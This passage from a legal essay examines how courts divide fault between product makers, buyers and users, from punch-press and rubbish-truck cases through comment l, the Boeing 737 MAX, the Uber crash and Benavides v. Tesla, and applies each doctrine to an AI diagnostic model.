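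Micallef had worked on the press for eight months and knew the danger, so he would have learned nothing new from a warning. But the manufacturer's staff had watched operators do the same thing. An engineer testified that at least three kinds of guard were available, two of them for over thirty years, and that none would have got in the way.

In *Micallef v. Miehle Co* (1976), the New York Court of Appeals overruled *Campo* and ordered a new trial. The court placed responsibility on whoever could best remove the danger. Manufacturers now had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks, obvious or not, in both the intended use of a product and other foreseeable uses. To decide what was reasonable, a jury would weigh the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of preventing it, much as in the Hand formula. Judge Cooke endorsed the criticism that the old rule treated users as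 having accepted any obvious risk, even without proof that they had noticed it. He also quoted a Washington court's view that the law should discourage bad design, not encourage it "in its obvious form".

Micallef could still lose at the new trial, because the manufacturer could use the obviousness of the danger as evidence that he had been careless. New York's comparative-fault rule covered only cases arising from September 1975 onwards, so a finding that his carelessness had contributed substantially to the accident would bar his claim completely. After *Micallef*, the user's knowledge of a danger no longer determined whether the manufacturer owed a duty, but it still helped determine whether the user had taken reasonable care.

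### Safeguards left to the employer

John Bexiga Jr. was 18 and still in high school when he took a night job at a factory in Rahway, New Jersey. On June 11, 1966, his foreman moved him to a ten-ton punch press he had never used and showed him how it worked. He had to place a metal disc on the die and press a foot pedal, which brought down a ram to punch two holes. After forty minutes and about 270 discs, he reached back to straighten one just as his foot went to the pedal, and the ram crushed his right hand.

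Havir, the press's manufacturer, had some reason to think the factory owner was responsible for safety. Buyers customarily fitted the safety devices to presses of this size, and a state statute required factory owners to put guards on them. The lower courts accepted this reasoning and dismissed the case.

In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972), the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back for a new trial. The family's expert had testified that buyers "almost never" fitted the safety devices, and the court would not leave workers' safety to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". It held that a manufacturer that could feasibly install a necessary safeguard could not escape liability just because it expected someone else to do so. Neither the custom nor the statute decided the case in Havir's favour.

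The court left the choice of a gate or guardrail to the buyer, because these suited some jobs and obstructed others. But the expert also described a control with two buttons, spaced so that the operator needed both hands to start the press and could not have either hand under the ram. Because he testified that this control suited every normal job, and manufacturers already fitted it to larger presses, a jury could find Havir's press defective without it.

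The same distinction is useful for AI. An alert that a scan is too blurred for the model to read reliably would help in every hospital, so a developer that follows *Bexiga* would build it in. How many doubtful scans should go to a second radiologist depends on the hospital's staff and patients, so the hospital is better placed than the developer to decide. A law requiring hospitals to train radiologists would not by itself excuse the developer for omitting the alert, just as the factory statute did not excuse Havir.

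Havir also blamed Bexiga for putting his hand under the ram while pressing the pedal. The court rejected that defence because the missing safety device was meant to prevent that mistake. By the same reasoning, a developer that leaves out a check meant to catch inattentive users should not be able to rely on the user's inattention as a defence. But the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case. According to a history by the New Jersey Courts, the court later set separate defences for workers, consumers and sophisticated users in *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry* (1979).

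### Adequate warnings and unsafe designs

A Massachusetts case tested whether a warning alone could be enough. On October 14, 1970, Leslie Uloth, a labourer for the town of Amesbury, was collecting rubbish with a truck that had a step at the back for workers to ride on. Just above the step, a steel blade swept rubbish into the truck, closing against the edge like a pair of scissors. Uloth started the blade and lit a cigarette. When he heard the engine grow louder, he thought the truck was about to leave and jumped onto the step. He slipped, and the blade cut off his foot.

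In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978), a jury found that two manufacturers had been negligent in their design but not in their warnings. The manufacturers appealed, arguing that a designer's main duty was to warn and that an obvious danger needed no warning. Justice Abrams of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected any rule that let a manufacturer meet its whole responsibility to workers with a warning.

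She gave several reasons why warnings often fail. They add little when the danger is plain. A worker who understands the danger may be able to avoid it only by leaving the job. A warning also cannot stop people from reacting by instinct, forgetting, or briefly losing concentration. Uloth's expert had listed changes that would have reduced the danger, including steps on the side of the truck and a lever that stopped the blade when the worker let go. Other companies already used several of them. A plaintiff could take a design claim to the jury by showing that an available change would reduce the risk without undue cost or loss of performance.

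The facts also show how easily training can fail. Amesbury tried to pair inexperienced workers with experienced ones. But on the day of the accident a regular crew member fell ill, Uloth volunteered to replace him, and the man working beside him had been in the job for a week. Uloth had never received instructions about the blade. Side steps would have worked regardless of who was on the crew.

The manufacturers also argued that a machine that worked as intended could not have been negligently designed. Abrams replied that such a rule would punish a company whose safety device failed but protect one that had never installed a safety device. AI developers would face the same perverse incentive if courts held them liable for a faulty safety filter but not for leaving the filter out.

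Under *Uloth*, users must still take care. In a footnote, Abrams distinguished momentary, foreseeable lapses from careless or consciously reckless conduct. When a radiologist misses one tumour late in a long shift, it looks more like a momentary lapse. Approving forty scans without opening them looks careless or reckless, and a court could reasonably assign a larger share of the fault to a radiologist who did that. A federal appeals court cited the decision as recently as 2026, according to Go Syfert's *Uloth v. City Tank Corp*, a page that tracks later citations.

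### Comment l

*Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021) compares the American Law Institute's two restatements, which take opposite positions on warnings. Under comment j, an official note to section 402A of the 1965 text, a seller may assume that users will read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Comment l, a note to section 2 of the 1998 text, requires a safer design when the seller can reasonably adopt one and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. Under this comment, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If no safer design is reasonably possible, adequate warnings will normally be enough.

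Suppose the diagnostic model misses small tumours near the diaphragm, causing ten injuries a year across all the hospitals that use it, and each injury costs $100,000. A warning to radiologists would prevent four of these injuries. Retraining the model would cost $200,000 and prevent five of the remaining six in the first year alone. Under comment j, a court would assume that every radiologist followed the warning, and would find no defect if the model was safe for those who did. Under comment l, the developer would have to retrain the model, because spending $200,000 would prevent $500,000 of harm that the warning would not.

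If retraining cost $600,000 and brought only that one year's benefit, the warning would probably be enough. The user's care therefore still matters under comment l. The more errors users can be shown to catch, the less a developer has to spend on removing them, so a court needs to know how people actually behave after a warning rather than how they should behave.

Texas followed the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), even though the user had ignored a warning. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. The label told users never to do this. But other manufacturers had switched to a stronger bead, the edge that holds a tyre on its rim, and testimony indicated that their design would have prevented his injuries. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the judgment in his favour.

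Some courts still apply the older rule. Moore and Lewis describe *Hickerson v. Yamaha Motor Corporation*, in which a federal appeals court applied South Carolina law to a jet ski injury. The court concluded that adequate warnings defeated the design defect claim, because the state's legislature had adopted the comments to section 402A in 1974. Moore and Lewis think the court overlooked a later decision by South Carolina's highest court, which had adopted the 1998 test for design defects. A developer's warning may therefore protect it more in one state than in another.

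### Buyers who take over responsibility

The law sometimes lets a manufacturer rely on someone further down the supply chain. Four doctrines matter most, and each depends on what the buyer or user knows or controls.

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, can weigh the drug's risks and benefits, and decides whether the patient gets it. The manufacturer must still give the doctor adequate information. The protection weakens when no doctor makes an individual decision, as in a mass vaccination campaign, and New Jersey limits it when a company advertises directly to patients. The legal scholar Ausness attributes the special treatment of drugs, vaccines and medical devices in product law to their high social value.

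A radiologist using the diagnostic model looks like a learned intermediary because she sees the scan, she makes the final decision, and the patient never deals with the developer. But she can weigh the model's risks only if the developer tells her how often it fails and on which patients, and even then she may be unable to check a particular result. She may also have to use the model because the hospital bought it. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public has no intermediary.

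Under the sophisticated user doctrine, a manufacturer need not warn people about a danger they already know, or should know because of their training. In California, for example, the maker of an air conditioner need not tell a certified technician that heating the refrigerant can produce toxic gas. The law firm Hanson Bridgett traces the supplier's duty to warn to section 388 of the first Restatement, published in 1934. That section applies only if the supplier has no reason to believe that users will recognise the danger.

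The user's knowledge has to concern the particular danger. Every radiologist knows that AI models make mistakes, but she may not know that one model misses small tumours near the diaphragm. She could learn this from experience, as clinicians at Duke learned about the sepsis system they used, though an update may make her knowledge out of date. A large hospital that has tested the model thoroughly has a better claim to be sophisticated, but its knowledge helps the radiologist only if it reaches her. California therefore requires a supplier that relies on an informed buyer to have good reason to expect the buyer to pass the warning on.

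Both doctrines mainly limit the duty to warn. A patient could still sue over the model's design if the developer could have retrained the model cheaply.

A component supplier that sells a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. The maker of an ordinary electric switch, for example, cannot supervise every machine that contains one. Under section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, the supplier is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in fitting the part into the finished product and the combination was defective. The assembler therefore needs control over the design of the finished product and enough information about the part to use it safely.

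This is the most promising of the four for developers of general-purpose models, whose customers are often companies that build products on those models. It fits best when the buyer makes the decisive changes, as when the university in Ramakrishnan's example carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. It fits badly when the error comes from the original training, because the component is then arguably defective, and a buyer with no access to the training data could neither discover nor correct the problem. Many developers also keep running the model on their own computers, update it after the sale and help large customers adapt it, while a switch manufacturer does none of this once the switch has left the factory.

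**Optional safety equipment.** In 1988 Huntington Coach, a New York company with 190 school buses, bought ten new ones from Thomas Built but declined an optional alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed. Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, had worked there for over thirty years. He thought the alarm "screams", and neighbours were already complaining about noise from the bus yard. He told his drivers to be careful and to sound the horn before backing up. That September a colleague reversed one of the new buses into a driver, Concetta Scarangella, severely injuring her.

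The New York Court of Appeals, in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), ruled that she could not take her claim about the missing alarm to a jury. A manufacturer is not liable for leaving a safety feature optional if three conditions hold:

- The buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows that the feature is available.
- The product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it, given how the buyer will use the product.

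Clifford probably knew more about his yard than any bus manufacturer could. Yet Scarangella heard no horn before the bus hit her, and nobody produced evidence that the driver had sounded it. The court later conceded that the employer had failed to manage the risk while the manufacturer kept its defence. Workers' compensation law shielded Huntington from a direct suit, so Scarangella had no tort claim over the missing alarm against either company. Huntington had relied on an instruction to its workers instead of an alarm, and Scarangella, who bore the risk, had no part in that choice.

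The New York Court of Appeals decided that later case, *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, in 2019. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days, and a nine-foot tree slid into its open cab and crushed him. The loader cost about $22,000, and an optional door that might have saved him cost between $800 and $1,000. A jury awarded his estate $1 million, assigning half the fault to the rental company and a quarter each to the manufacturer and its distributor. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial for the manufacturer and distributor. It held that a rental company may know its customers well enough to choose optional safety equipment for them, and that the trial judge should not have asked the jury whether the loader was safe "to be put in the rental market". The majority also worried about cost, since the loader took up to 150 attachments with different safety devices.

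Judge Rivera dissented. She thought the defence should apply only if the ultimate user, or someone who controlled the place where the product was used, knew enough to weigh the risks. Fasolas had rented the machine without that knowledge, and the rental company did not control his worksite.

Her version of the rule would make more difference for AI than for loaders, because so many people use AI systems that someone else configured. Suppose the developer offers an optional second model that rechecks every "clear" scan. A hospital that has tried both versions on its own patients, and has two doctors read each scan anyway, could make an informed decision to decline it, but a small clinic that has seen only a sales brochure could not. The clinic might not know the option exists. In a 2021 ruling on the New York Courts website, an employer's testimony that he "didn't know" he could have bought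 a reversing alarm was enough to put the defence in doubt. The radiologist would typically have no say at either place. Most parents also wouldn't know a chatbot well enough to judge the risk of leaving its optional child-safety settings off.

### The education theory of fault

These doctrines all depend on who knew what, but they give little guidance on who should have found out and told the others. The roboticists Smart and Grimm and the law professor Hartzog try to fill that gap in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021). They argue that nobody can fully predict how a complex robot will behave, which makes it hard to call its developer careless for a surprising accident. But developers can control how much they test a robot and how clearly they explain its limits, so a court could look for fault in those choices.

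They divide the people involved into developers, who build the underlying technology, "procurers", who assemble it into a system for a particular use, and end users. In the example used throughout, the hospital is roughly the procurer and the radiologist the end user. Fault can then arise from four kinds of failure:

- A syntactic failure occurs when the system misidentifies something because its sensors don't measure what people assume they do. A museum's security robot might photograph the faces in its portraits, because its software detects patterns of pixels and not people. Developers should explain such weaknesses to procurers.
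- A semantic failure occurs when software does not capture what people meant. The hospital might ask for a model that marks scans "needing a closer look" and receive one that marks only likely cancers, ignoring a collapsed lung. The hospital should state its needs precisely, and the developer should explain how it turned them into software.
- A testing failure occurs when a necessary test is missing or badly done. A robot tested in a warehouse only on moonless Friday nights may fail under a full moon. This is mainly the developer's fault, though it may be the procurer's if it never described the conditions of use.
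- A warning failure occurs when users don't learn about problems that they could have avoided. Procurers owe this warning to end users, and developers owe it to procurers.

The theory places most of the burden on the teacher, and the end user has no general duty to study the system. Smart and colleagues would shift fault to a user or procurer who uses a robot in untested conditions after a clear warning, but only if the warning made it reasonably possible to avoid the harm. They prefer a specific limit, such as not driving an automated car off paved roads, to a broad disclaimer that a robot may be unpredictable, because such a disclaimer gives users no guidance and makes them accept large risks. The hospital is both a learner and a teacher, so it can be at fault for failing to ask the developer the right questions or for failing to train its staff.

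This would give courts concrete evidence, such as test records, specifications and the messages between the companies. In the hospital case, a jury could ask whether the developer had tested scans from old machines, whether it reported the results, and whether the hospital passed them on. The jury could assign percentages of fault more easily from those answers than from a general impression of who was careless. Smart and colleagues offer the idea as a "provocation" that needs more work, and they accept that strict liability may be better in some settings. They also don't say how much testing is enough, beyond weighing the cost of a test against the risk of omitting it.

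The education theory is weaker when a developer knows about a flaw and explains it well. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model misses tumours near the diaphragm, and trains every radiologist to look there, although it could have fixed the problem for $200,000. None of the four failures has clearly occurred. Smart and colleagues want developers to respond to known unpredictability with further testing, safeguards or an adequate warning, and would accept a warning alone when the risk is small enough. They insist on a safer product mainly when effective warning is impossible. Comment l reverses that order by requiring a safer design wherever one is reasonable and relying on warnings for the danger that remains. A court that applied the education theory without comment l could reward a developer for teaching users to work around a defect it should have repaired.

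Smart and colleagues argue that if no warning can prepare a relaxed driver to take over from a partly automated car in an emergency, the company must make the car safe however the driver behaves, or not sell it. Plaintiffs have since brought failure-to-warn claims against Tesla over its driver-assistance system. Aircraft manufacturers faced similar claims about pilots' training decades earlier.

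## How have courts divided fault between pilots, drivers and the makers of automation?

Autopilots have flown aircraft since the 1910s, and American law has generally held the pilot responsible for what the autopilot does. Federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), an Army plane on autopilot had collided with a small private plane. A federal court in Ohio ruled that the Army crew still had to keep a constant lookout. Drivers of partly automated cars now face much the same rule, though they don't have a pilot's training.

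### Pilots, airlines and aircraft makers

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang, surveys the history of autopilot litigation. They found that control of the aircraft had moved steadily from pilots to machines, while legal responsibility had mostly stayed with pilots. People credited automation with making flight safer and blamed human error when a plane crashed. Elish later applied the same analysis to the 2009 crash of Air France 447.

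Court rulings may exaggerate this pattern, because manufacturers settle many crash claims before a court decides their share of the blame. When a professional pilot is found at fault, the airline normally pays the damages, but a private motorist has only an insurance policy, which may cover a small part of the damages from a fatal crash.

Families have sometimes argued that the manufacturer should have trained the pilot better. Gary Prokop had recently bought a Cirrus SR22, a light aircraft more advanced than the one he was used to. In January 2003 he took off in Minnesota with a friend, James Kosak, flew into poor visibility and crashed. Both men died. The purchase included training by a foundation linked to the University of North Dakota, but the families said the instructor had skipped a lesson on using the autopilot to escape bad weather. A jury assigned 37.5 percent of the fault to Cirrus,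 37.5 percent to the foundation and 25 percent to Prokop.

In *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corp* (2012), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled for Cirrus and the foundation. It held that a manufacturer's duty to warn may require adequate instructions but does not require training the user. Cirrus had supplied adequate instructions in writing. A manufacturer in Minnesota can therefore omit part of the training it offers and still meet its duty to warn. The court did not address whether a warning can excuse an unsafe design.

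The crash of American Airlines Flight 965 produced a clearer division of fault. On December 20, 1995, the Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, at night, and its pilots wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. But when they entered R in the navigation computer, the first beacon it offered was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than a hundred miles away. They selected it without checking, and the autopilot turned the plane east. By the time they noticed and turned back, there were mountains between them and the airport. They tried to climb but left the speed brakes extended, and the plane hit a ridge, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

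Colombian investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had continued a rushed approach after losing track of where they were. American settled many of the families' claims and then sought contributions from Jeppesen, which had supplied the chart and navigation data, and Honeywell, which had made the computer. In June 2000 a federal jury in Miami assigned 75 percent of the fault to American, 17 percent to Jeppesen and 8 percent to Honeywell.

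The jury assigned suppliers a quarter of the blame for an accident in which trained professionals had made several obvious mistakes. It had that chance because American had the money and a strong reason to sue the suppliers. The radiologist in the hospital example might have an equally good argument that a developer's confusing display misled her, but she would find it much harder to pay for the experts needed to prove it.

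### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could fly it with little extra training. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

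Boeing had treated the pilots as the safeguard against this kind of failure. In its safety analysis, it assumed that they would recognise the movement and correct it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. The House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested whether pilots would respond as assumed when a faulty sensor set off many alarms at once.

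Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid more training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator time. It persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and when Lion Air considered simulator training, Boeing staff talked the airline out of it. Boeing therefore relied on pilots to react quickly while withholding the information and practice that would have made a quick reaction more likely.

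The pilots' conduct remained in dispute. The NTSB later argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by correctly following the existing procedures, and criticised Ethiopia's final report for not covering this adequately. Even if the NTSB was right, designers cannot rely on every crew in the world to respond almost perfectly.

No jury has divided the fault between Boeing and the Ethiopian pilots, because in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on that flight. A Chicago jury that awarded one family more than $28 million in November 2025 decided only the amount. Prosecutors also charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the regulator about MCAS, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A judge dismissed the charge in 2025 at the government's request. Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot and the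 only individual charged, was acquitted.

### Prosecuting the driver

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking down repeatedly. Police concluded that she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it.

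The NTSB's 2019 report describes a series of failures by Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it discarded the record of her movement each time. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to reduce false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the accident.

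Uber had also weakened its human safeguard by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one some months earlier, and by rarely reviewing the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

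In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with some of Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of her death, so no civil jury assigned percentages of fault.

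The decision not to charge Uber does not mean that the company was careful. Criminal negligence requires a much worse departure from reasonable conduct than civil negligence, and prosecutors can more easily prove it against one person recorded on video than against a company whose employees each made part of the decision. But only the driver received a criminal record.

California's first major case of this kind involved a car sold to the public. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing its two occupants, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Despite its name, Autopilot on these cars only helps with steering and speed, and the driver must supervise it constantly. Prosecutors charged Riad, but not Tesla, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded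 no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

### Trials that Tesla won

Few civil suits over Autopilot reach a jury because Tesla often settles them (WYSU, 2025). Tesla won two of the early trials, both in California state courts in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a median on a Los Angeles street and the airbag broke her jaw. Tesla replied that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. The jury awarded her nothing, and jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

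*Molander v. Tesla* concerned a Model 3 that left a highway at 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire, killing its owner, Micah Lee, and badly injuring his two passengers. The plaintiffs blamed a fault in Autopilot. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect, by nine votes to three. The verdict is weak evidence on whether a company may rely on drivers to supervise its system, because the jury could have rejected the claim for lack of proof that the system was driving.

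The victims in both trials had been inside the Tesla, but those in the next major case were standing beside the road, so nobody could argue that they had agreed to use Autopilot or ignored its warnings.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road with bends, cyclists and stopped cars. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited its speed to 45 miles per hour on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The car kept steering itself, and about a minute before the crash the dashboard displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he overrode it.

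McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's cameras detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, and he later agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

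McGee had a long record of inattention. Autopilot sensed whether the driver's hands were turning the wheel slightly, and after three warnings it locked the driver out for the rest of the drive. McGee had been locked out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He had learned to end lockouts by pulling over and shifting into Park and then back into Drive, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

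The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering feature to highways and limited-access roads and required a fully attentive driver. The software did not enforce that limit, although it could identify the type of road from GPS, which it used to set the 45-mile-per-hour maximum. The feature also would not work if a door was open or the driver's seatbelt was unfastened.

McGee's testimony helped both sides. He accepted that he was responsible for driving the car and that it would not stop at signs, but he also said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would brake for a parked car.

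Two experts for the plaintiffs said that Tesla had trained drivers badly, but Judge Beth Bloom allowed only one of them to testify about it. Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, had spoken to more than fifty Tesla owners who had received no training. Bloom excluded his opinion because he had not explained what McGee needed to learn, what standard the training should have met, or how training would have made this crash less likely.

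Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, said that the driver, McGee, had received no training, had taken no compulsory tutorial, and did not know that he could open the manual on the car's screen. Tesla's experts agreed that the company gave no formal instruction on Autopilot's limits and that drivers learned mostly by trial and error. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings had no study linking these facts to crashes, but Judge Bloom considered her experience and the evidence about McGee's beliefs enough for a jury to hear.

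Her opinion would have been hard to use in Minnesota, where *Glorvigen* separates warnings from training. The Florida ruling decided only what evidence the jury could consider, so it does not create a general duty to train car buyers either. But it shows that a plaintiff who blames poor training needs to identify a specific misunderstanding and connect it to the accident.

**The missing safeguards.** The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have designed the car differently in three ways:

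- Tesla could have used geofencing, a location-based limit, to switch Autopilot off on roads it was not designed for. Cummings testified that General Motors and Ford already restricted their systems to suitable highways.
- It could have monitored the driver's face with a camera and locked out repeat offenders for longer. McGee had a hand on the wheel during the last twenty seconds, so the wheel sensor registered nothing wrong while he looked at the floor.
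- It could have made the car warn him or brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane, such as the Tahoe.

Moore proposed a one-week lockout from Autopilot after each violation. Tesla objected that nobody could know whether McGee would have been locked out that day, because he might have driven differently in the preceding weeks. Bloom answered that this possibility also helped the plaintiffs, because either the threat of losing Autopilot would have made McGee more attentive, or he would have kept misusing it and probably lost it. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension.

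The plaintiffs' best design argument is for a longer lockout. Under the Hand formula, this argument is strong because the lockout needed no new sensor and Tesla already had a record of this driver's inattention. Geofencing would also have been cheap, but it would have taken a useful feature away from attentive drivers on thousands of roads.

### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It valued the harm at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct and which it imposed on Tesla alone. Early reports such as Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) therefore gave a total of $329 million. Tesla owes about $243 million, because it pays only its own share of the compensation:

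| Millions of dollars | Angulo | Benavides family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 70.0 | 59.0 | 129.0 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 46.9 | 39.5 | 86.4 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 23.1 | 19.5 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.0 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.6 |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. They cannot collect his $86.4 million share of the damages from Tesla, so they will bear part of the loss unless he or his insurer paid that much. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, far less than the verdict against it.

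The business-funded Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict-liability claims, so the jury did not decide whether Tesla had been negligent. Florida courts accept both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test for design defects, and the defence law firm WSHB reports that Bloom found enough evidence for a trial under either. Much of the argument was still about what a reasonable carmaker would have done in 2019.

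Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026 and, according to Insurance Journal, said the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### Tesla's case on appeal

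Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, on a road he drove every week, towards a stop sign where he had always braked himself. Moore and Cummings both conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even in a car without Autopilot.

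Florida law also requires juries to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, which gives Tesla an argument on each safeguard. Tesla says that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, used geofencing. The CT6 let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac had more reason to limit where they could do so. Only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver. Under guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, drivers decided when to use systems like Autopilot.

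Tesla's evidence on braking is especially strong. Emergency braking in 2019 responded to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, while the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. Braking for every object beside the road would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. The software that spotted the Tahoe was collecting data for future features and had no connection to the brakes. Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name any car that would have stopped, and says they never tried to. Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if any theory put to the jury lacked enough evidence, so a weak braking theory matters even if the other two are sound.

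Tesla defends its warnings by pointing to the manual, the message that appeared whenever a driver switched on the steering feature, and McGee's admission that he knew he had to watch the road. It adds that a better manual would have made no difference because McGee never read the one he had. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with insurers and other business groups, argues that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving can kill.

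The Chamber also thinks the verdict gives manufacturers a bad incentive. A company that sold a car with no driver assistance would not have faced this suit, while Tesla added a feature that it says makes most drivers safer and now owes $243 million for not adding more. Justice Abrams had a similar concern in *Uloth*, the rubbish-truck case, when she refused to favour companies that left out safety devices. But Autopilot also changes how drivers behave, and if it encourages them to look away, a court has to judge the feature and its safeguards together.

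Tesla also objects to evidence it considers irrelevant, including Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, other Autopilot crashes and the company's handling of the crash data. Before the trial, Bloom found that Tesla had not withheld data in bad faith. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025, after the trial, a judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations because a researcher had recovered data that Tesla had said did not exist.

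The punitive damages may be the part of the award most likely to be reduced. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, noting evidence that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that such damages should be unavailable when a manufacturer follows industry standards, works to reduce the risks, or bears less of the blame than someone else. It says all three were true here.

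Tesla and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the punitive damages cut to at most three times the compensation, the normal limit in Florida. They would apply the limit to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, which gives about $128 million. If the court applied it to the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the punitive award would stand. Tesla also argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here, which would cut its total bill to about $85 million.

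### The plaintiffs' reply

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, called the crash a case of "shared responsibility" in *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*, and the jury had already put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, McGee. An accident can have more than one legal cause, so McGee's recklessness excuses Tesla only if the car's design and warnings made no real difference. The plaintiffs had to show that a safer design would probably have prevented the crash, and Bloom ruled that their experts did not have to be certain.

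Under Florida law, following industry standards is evidence of a sound design but does not prove it. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers confine automated driving to the conditions it was designed for and find better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention. It sent the recommendations to six companies, including Tesla, which did not respond. Tesla contends that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later rejected them. But NHTSA then investigated Autopilot and found that it encouraged drivers to trust it while doing too little to keep them attentive. Tesla issued a recall in 2023 that covered 2.3 million cars, according to Fortune.

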